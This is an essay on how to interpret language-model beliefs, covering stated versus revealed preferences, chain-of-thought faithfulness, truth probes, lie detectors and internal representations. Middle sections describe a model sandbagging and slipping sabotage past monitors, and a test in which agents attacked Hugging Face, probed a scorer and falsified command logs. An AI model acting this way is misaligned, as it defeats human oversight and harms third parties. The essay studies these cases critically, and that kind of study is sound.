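The hiker who called a bridge safe but walked round it showed by that choice how confident she was. Economists similarly distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) expected the two to diverge in language models because they diverge in people, and models learn from text that people wrote.

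Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, looked for such a divergence in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked each model which of two values mattered more, and used the answers to rank 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They then ranked the same values by the actions the model chose in moral dilemmas. To compare two rankings of *n* items, let *d* be the number of places by which an item's position differs between them. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

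ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 16 values, a value's position typically differed by about seven places between the two rankings, slightly more than expected if they were unrelated. The minus signs mean little, because chance could easily produce correlations of this size with so few values. The models' statements didn't help predict their choices, though the models didn't choose the opposite of what they had said.

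The models' choices were also more consistent than their statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices scored 0.762 across different kinds of dilemma, while its statements scored only 0.550 across different wordings of the direct question. GPT-4o scored 0.692 and 0.629. This supports Lewis's advice to start with all of a speaker's behaviour and not just with what he says about himself.

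However, the direct questions forced each model to pick one value. A person asked whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, without the option to say that it depends, may pick one more or less at random, and her answer then won't predict what she does. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 24 models and allowed them to answer "equal" or "depends". The models gave these answers in at least 48% of the comparisons between values, and some gave them every time.

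When the researchers left out the neutral answers and ranked the values using only the remaining answers, the rankings matched the choices in the dilemmas much better. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because few definite choices remained.

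Much of the apparent conflict between what the models said and what they chose therefore came from how the researchers asked. Mahajan and colleagues take the neutral answers as a sign of indeterminate preferences. That may be right for some of them, but "depends" can also be an accurate answer from someone with definite preferences. A nurse might keep a patient's secrets from journalists but tell the surgeon, and know what she would do in each case, without ranking privacy above or below truthfulness. To tell indeterminate preferences from definite ones that vary with the situation, an interpreter would have to change the details of a dilemma and see whether the choices changed in an orderly way.

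Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make the models' choices match their rankings, and the Claude models' choices matched less well than before. A model's stated ranking may therefore have little influence on its choices, even when the model can read the ranking as it chooses. But a list of 16 values is hard to apply to a particular dilemma, so this isn't strong evidence that the models' stated values were insincere.

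*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic objection to most earlier studies, that the models never faced consequences. If a model picks an action in a story and nothing follows, its choice is only another statement about what it would do. The researchers therefore gave 20 leading models from ten companies a choice between tasks and had them carry out the one they chose. All the models had similar preferences. Among questions, for example, they favoured requests to explain a concept or find the cause of a fault.

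These choices are closer to the husband's decision to stay in the house, because the model has to do what it has chosen. But a person who picks a dull task has to put up with boredom, and the choices don't show what, if anything, the model has to put up with. It may simply pick the kind of task that was common in its training. The similarity between the 20 models fits that explanation, since their developers use much of the same text and train them for similar requests.

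### Whether written reasoning reports what changed an answer

If the reasoning a model writes before answering showed what led to the answer, an interpreter would have much better evidence about the model than she has about the husband. Researchers often test whether it does by adding a hint to the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then repeat the question, adding that a Stanford professor favours a different option, which they choose at random. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

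Models often don't acknowledge the hints that influence their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint only 25% of the time. It also reports a keyword count on open-weight reasoning models, in which the hint appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

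A fair test has to allow for answers that would have changed without the hint. Suppose a model changes nine answers in 100 when it answers the same four-option questions again. About three of those changes will land on the hinted option by chance. If 20 answers switch to the hinted option when the hint is added, then about three of them would probably have switched anyway, and reasoning that leaves out the hint is accurate in those cases. But these chance switches are too few to explain why a model fails to mention the hint three times in four.

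Counting mentions can also mislead in both directions. A model may mention the professor while checking an answer it reached on other grounds. It may also explain its answer accurately without mentioning him. If a friend tells you to look again at option C, and you then see a good argument for it, you can give the argument as your reason and leave out the friend. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues similarly that reasoning can be faithful, meaning true to what produced the answer, even if it never mentions the hint.

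*Thought Branches* (2025) recommends restarting a model's reasoning at different points to find out how a hint affects it. If the model reaches the hinted answer in half of the continuations from one sentence and in nearly all of them from the next, most of the shift toward that answer happened in the step between the two. If the proportion rises a little with every sentence, the hint has biased the whole argument without being mentioned in it.

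*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared a model's reasoning when it gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. After the researchers removed the part that stated the basis for the answer, the remaining texts were 96% as similar as two pieces of reasoning that led to the same answer. Among the models tested, only GPT-4o's reasoning changed clearly when its answer did.

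This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the written steps often don't decide the answer. Two judges can go through the same evidence in nearly the same words and reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how much to trust one witness. A measure of overall similarity would barely detect that disagreement, even though it decided both verdicts.

None of these results rules out that a model believes its final answer. A shopper may pick a jar because it is at eye level, say that she chose it for its quality, and sincerely believe that it is the best one. Her belief is an ordinary one, but she is mistaken about where it came from. The same could be true of a model that accepts a hint and then gives other reasons for its answer. An interpreter should therefore treat a model's written reasoning as part of what it says, and still compare it with what the model does.

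The interpreter also has to consider what a model's written reasoning leaves out. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how much a reader can detect about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Everything in the reasoning could be accurate, yet it could still omit a fact the reader needs.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed OpenAI document, which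 reports the decline in monitorability across most lengths of output.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text. The tests therefore show that Astra can conceal things when told to, but not that it usually does. The ability still matters to an interpreter, because if a speaker can't control what appears in its reasoning, the absence of a thought is fairly good evidence that the thought played no part. The more control the speaker has, the weaker that evidence becomes.

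### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them began to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then tried to work out why. They had about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

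METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test. Many of them were already convinced that their tasks were impossible to solve legitimately, and they had found a way to produce the required answers, so stolen answers would have gained them little. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers.

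That belief was false, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The investigators could still make sense of the agents by attributing the belief to them, much as Grandy's interpreter makes sense of the traveller who sees a mirage. This explanation fits some agents better than others. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation for Redwood, reports that the most common motive in the agents' reasoning was to learn about the scorer. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for access to shared resources.

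According to METR, the agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway. Davidson's teacher likewise acts against his own better judgement when he insults a student. METR attributes the agents' behaviour to their belief that the research would be useful to the group and to a general inclination to help other agents. On this account, they could have meant what they wrote about ethics but had a stronger motive to join the attack.

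The evidence has several weaknesses. Agents had falsified the recorded output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot. The records were also so long that GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, and it often adopted the agent's point of view. METR warns that its summaries may give "an overly charitable picture" of the agents' reasoning and deception. In one case, Sol described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. An interpreter can look for the agent's reasons, as charity in Davidson's sense requires, without making the act look better than it was.

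Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators. Another model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. The investigators therefore couldn't explain the scorer to a fresh copy of that model and see whether it would still join the attack.

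## Whether evidence from inside a model settles what it believes

A model that controls what it writes in its reasoning can leave out the thought an interpreter wants to find. Researchers can look for that thought in the numbers the network computes as it produces each token. A brain scan shows only roughly what happens in the Capgras husband's head, but anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it exactly, change one and run the network again. If a belief is an inner state, these numbers should be excellent evidence of what a model believes, once somebody has worked out what they represent.

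### How a probe works

When a model processes a sentence, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called the layer's activity. A probe is a small separate program that receives these numbers, but not the sentence itself, and classifies the sentence, for example as true or false.

Suppose the activity consisted of just two numbers, *a* and *b*. To train a probe, researchers record both numbers for some sentences they know to be true and some they know to be false. A program then looks for weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a threshold *c* such that

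*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* > *c*

holds for the true sentences and fails for the false ones. On a graph of *a* against *b*, this means drawing a straight line with the true sentences on one side. In the invented figures below, the program has trained on the first four sentences and settled on the rule *a* + *b* > 0.

| Sentence | Actually true? | *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
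| Paris is in France | Yes | 3 | 2 | 5 | True |
| Lima is in Peru | Yes | 2 | 3 | 5 | True |
| Paris is in Peru | No | −2 | −3 | −5 | False |
| Lima is in France | No | −3 | −2 | −5 | False |
| Whales are mammals | Yes | 2 | 2 | 4 | True |
| Whales are fish | No | −3 | −3 | −6 | False |
| Paris is not in Peru | Yes | 2 | −3 | −1 | False |
| Lima is not in France | Yes | 3 | −2 | 1 | True |
| Paris is not in France | No | −2 | 3 | 1 | True |
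| Lima is not in Peru | No | −3 | 2 | −1 | False |

The probe classifies the training sentences correctly, as well as sentences about whales, a topic that wasn't in its training. But it gets only half of the sentences with "not" right, which is no better than guessing. The number *a* is positive whenever a sentence is true, while *b* is positive whenever the sentence names two things that go together, such as Paris and France. A sentence without "not" is true exactly when the two things it names go together, so nothing in the training could separate *a* from *b*. Quine's linguist would have had the same trouble in a village where everyone took a certain fly as a sign of a rabbit.

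Early truth probes failed in much this way. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with impressive accuracy, but the sentences they used contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and discussed the results again in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

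Later researchers made progress on negation. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, who found two patterns of activity in language models. One tracks truth in general and carries over to new topics, while the other also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can easily mix the two, as the invented probe mixed *a* and *b*.

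A high score therefore shows that a simple formula can extract information from the model's activity that correlated with truth in the test sentences. That information might instead reflect another property, such as whether a sentence is widely believed or easy to check online. The score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't use her bones to know how old she is.

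### Lie detectors in 2026

Much recent work tries to detect lies. To train and test a lie detector, researchers need examples of a model asserting something it doesn't believe, so they must already have some way to find out what it believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes a common approach and counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The paper therefore judges its probe by the model's own behaviour in other conversations.

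Probes can still be useful. Police forces check breathalysers against blood tests, then rely on the breathalysers when no blood test is available. But a breathalyser works on new drivers because alcohol affects everyone's breath in a similar way. Different kinds of lie may not have similar effects inside a model, so a probe may not work on new kinds.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this by comparing two kinds of dishonest model. Some lied because a prompt gave them a motive to. Training had given another 13 hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Cooney verified these beliefs in the models' written reasoning and showed that they also affected tasks outside the training. On prompted lies from 31 open models, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the two probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the models' words did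 much worse.

Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still performed well, with an accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5. Cooney warns that this result is partly circular, because he had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

Role-play also causes trouble for probes. A model playing a conspiracy theorist will assert that the moon landings were faked, and it isn't obvious whether a lie detector should flag this as a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who hold false views, and tested eight probes on them. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. They did particularly badly when the researchers compared right and wrong answers from the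 same character, which is a fairer test because a probe could otherwise score well just by detecting that the model was playing such a character.

The failures might mean that some probes track what the character would believe, or that they track something unrelated to belief that happened to correlate with truth in their training data. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data that separates truth from such correlates. Even with perfect data, the interpreter would still have to decide whether she wants the beliefs of the character or of the network that plays it.

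### Four conditions on an inner belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an inner representation should meet, at least to some degree, before anyone treats it as a belief. They argue for looking inside models because behaviour is weak evidence of what a model believes. An economist can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering her a dollar for betting on the right one, but a model can't receive the dollar and may have no desire for money. This argument is weaker than it was in 2024, since AI agents now carry out long tasks in which their choices have effects.

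Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. A representation that was usually wrong wouldn't help explain why the model does so well. Herrmann and Levinstein link this condition to Davidson's principle of charity. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, which would be closer to Lewis's version of charity, but decided that reasonableness is too hard to test. Accuracy is easier to test, but only on settled questions, where the true answer is also the widely accepted one.

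Coherence requires the representation to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a claim is rephrased. If it marks "Paris is in France" as very probable, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as very improbable, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence alone isn't enough to show belief, because the claims in a consistent novel are coherent too.

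Uniformity requires a model to represent truth in the same way for every subject, so that a probe trained on sentences about cities also works on sentences about plants. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity. In their experiments, the pattern for truth differed even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities.

Finally, use requires the model to rely on the representation when producing its output. Researchers can test this by altering the model's internal activity. Suppose someone wants to save money and asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. If researchers shift the activity representing "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the more expensive one, it was probably using that representation. Such tests are harder for most beliefs, because a belief's effect on the output depends on what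 the model is trying to do. A liar needs true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, so the interpreter again has two unknowns, the model's beliefs and its goals.

The accuracy and coherence conditions bring rationality back in directly, because they require of an inner state roughly what Davidson's principles of correspondence and coherence require of a speaker. The use condition brings back part of Lewis's requirement that beliefs give an agent good reasons for what it does, since the altered model must go wrong in a way that makes sense. But all four conditions apply to the whole system of representation, not to each belief separately, so a model can meet them and still have an isolated belief as irrational as a delusion.

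Uniformity and use depend on more than behaviour. Two networks could answer every question identically even if one had a single code for truth and the other had thousands of unconnected ones. They could also differ in whether a state that tracks the truth influences their answers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that many theories of belief don't require inner representations. They defend uniformity mainly on practical grounds, because without it researchers wouldn't know where to look for a belief they hadn't already tested.

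### A record of a model's attitudes

Researchers can use a truth probe to answer only one question at a time. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a more ambitious goal called thought logging, in which a program would take in the facts about a network's computations and produce a running record of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, the record might list the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move.

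The record has to contain whole propositions, because the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it. It must also specify the attitude, since a system that predicts an earthquake is very different from one that wants to cause it. No record could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and so on without end. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the attitudes active at the time.

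Chalmers presents this as a new version of radical interpretation, in which the interpreter starts from the computation and relevant facts about the surroundings. Lewis never expected anyone to have all the physical facts about Karl, but researchers can come close to having all the facts about a network's computations.

An interpreter needs a theory of what gives an inner state its content to infer attitudes from those facts. According to Chalmers, most current theories use one or both of two principles. The information principle holds that a state represents what it correlates with under suitable conditions, such as those in which the system learned. The use principle holds that a state represents what the system's later processing and behaviour are directed at when the state is active. For example, researchers found a pattern in one of Anthropic's older models that became active for both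 text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When they amplified the pattern, the model talked about the bridge constantly. Both principles therefore suggest that the pattern represents the bridge.

Interpreting a system's internal states by the information they carry works well for things the system can detect, but less well for abstract matters such as democracy. Interpreting them by how the system uses them works better for those, but often leaves several interpretations open. A probe by itself relies on information, so researchers add experiments that alter the model's internal activity. Researchers must also choose the proposition in advance, and probes don't easily extend from beliefs to goals. One of the methods Chalmers describes partly avoids this choice by detecting names and countries separately and then working out which belong together, as in "Greg lives in Italy",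 though it covers only a few kinds of sentence.

Some philosophers will object that a network has no mind and so has no attitudes to record. Chalmers replies that the record could use broader notions of goal and representation, which apply even to a thermostat. This makes the programme easier to start, but we couldn't tell from such a record whether the model believes anything in the sense that the husband might.

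### Belief or working assumption

Friedman and Duede think internal methods are too fragile to identify beliefs unless researchers first study how a model behaves in many settings. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Accepting something means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A barrister might accept, for the length of a trial, that her client is innocent. The assumption guides her questions, fits with the rest of her case and affects everything from her opening speech to her choice of witnesses. A probe for "the client is innocent" might give the same result for her as for the client's mother, who believes it.

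To tell the two women apart, someone would have to change the setting. The barrister might refuse to lend the client money, because what she accepts depends on what is at stake. A belief should stay the same across settings and change with the evidence. Friedman and Duede propose varying a model's training, prompts, available tools and access to the conversation, and watching what it does each time.

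They support this with an example from biology. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists mapped how the fish responded to signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Researchers who study a network can also choose the wrong question. In experiments with Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers used them to look for black and white pieces or for "mine" and "yours".

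These examples make a good case for studying behaviour first, but they don't show that internal evidence adds nothing afterwards. Researchers could record a model's activity while changing the stakes, and look for a pattern that appears when the model believes a claim but not when it only accepts it. Friedman and Duede grant that internal methods can produce important results, but say that designing suitable data for such a test would be a research project in itself.

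### Words a model is ready to say

A method from Anthropic avoids the need to choose a proposition in advance. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a way of finding the words that a model is disposed to say, whether or not it ends up saying them. Write *h*ₗ for the activity at layer *l* and *h*_final for the activity at the last layer. They computed

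*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ,

which measures how much the final activity changes, on average, when the activity at layer *l* changes slightly. The average covers a thousand prompts and includes effects on later words as well as the next one. Averaging separates a general readiness to say "spider" from whatever the same activity happens to do in one conversation. The network already has a fixed way of turning its final activity into scores for words, so applying *J*ₗ to the activity at any layer gives a ranked list of words.

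The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared on the list in the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such replacements changed the answer as expected in 70% of 50 similar questions for Sonnet 4.5, and in 54% for a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

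This is much better evidence that the model uses the pattern than a probe's score is. It also suggests that the pattern has the right content, because the model draws the conclusion that would follow if the animal were an ant. But the method names each pattern after the word it makes the model more likely to say. An interpreter who reads "spider" off the list is assuming that the model's word "spider" has its usual meaning, so she still has to interpret the model's words to learn a pattern's content.

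The lists sometimes show what the model's output doesn't. When Sonnet 4.5 played a character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of its turn, but not when it answered as Claude. This could help an interpreter separate a performance from the assistant's own statements. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to choose between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and began its reply for it with the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly inside the network, yet the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. When they began its reply with a factual error instead, it nearly always corrected the error or stopped.

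The method covers only concepts with single-token names, and it produces a list with no structure. A list containing "wife", "impostor" and "not" wouldn't show whether the model took the woman to be an impostor or denied it. The method therefore doesn't supply the propositions or the attitudes that Chalmers wants to record. Another limit is that Anthropic was studying its own models, all now several versions old. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on an open model.

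The experiment most relevant to a split between words and conduct used a passage in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the replacement changed the model's reports and inferences on nearly every trial but barely changed its own writing.

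### Whether internal facts can break a tie

In practice, an interpreter never sees everything a model would do, and internal evidence helps her guess the rest. If a probe suggests that an agent has registered a fault in code it praised, she can check whether it avoids running that code. Philosophers of every school can accept this use of internal evidence, but they disagree about cases where two interpretations fit everything the system would do in any circumstances.

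Suppose two delivery agents tell customers that a bridge is safe but send their vans the long way round. The two would respond identically to every possible message and event. In the first agent, a single state represents the bridge as dangerous and controls the route. A further step turns that state into a reassuring answer for customers, and if researchers block that step, the agent answers that the bridge is dangerous. The second agent has no such step. One of its states represents the bridge as safe and controls its answers, while an unconnected state represents the bridge as dangerous and controls its routes. It is natural to call the first agent a liar and the second divided, though they differ only internally.

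Quine would say that nothing separates the two agents, because they share all their dispositions to speak and react. Blocking the step inside one agent wouldn't separate them either, because it reveals only how an altered agent would behave. An interpretationist who, like Davidson, starts from behaviour should agree. One who, like Lewis, gives the interpreter all the physical facts could say that the best interpretation of an answer takes account of how the agent produced it, and so call only one of the agents a liar. Someone who takes beliefs to be inner representations reaches that verdict more directly, because the agents contain different representations.

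The last two answers are more convincing here. Lying depends on why a speaker says something, and two people can say the same words for different reasons even if nobody could ever detect the difference. The public nature of language is a reason to think that the meanings of words must show in behaviour, but a much weaker reason to think that everything a speaker believes must.

However, internal facts can't always decide between interpretations. Suppose the state we say represents danger is active for exactly the bridges people have complained about, and would be in any circumstances. Its role inside the agent would be the same whether we said it represented danger or complaints. The shifted scheme on which "Ada" refers to Ben raises the same problem, because an interpreter can shift the reference of inner states as well as names. To exclude such schemes, a theorist of inner representations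 would have to appeal to something else, such as what in the agent's surroundings causes those states. Chalmers accepts that if content depends on the surroundings, an interpreter will need to know about them as well as the computation.

Internal facts can also fail to settle which belief a model has. After the replacement, Claude contained a pattern for "French" that controlled what it said about the passage and what it inferred, while something else kept it writing in Spanish. We could know every step of both processes and still disagree about which language Claude took the passage to be in, because we would have to decide how many of a belief's usual effects a state must have to count as a belief.
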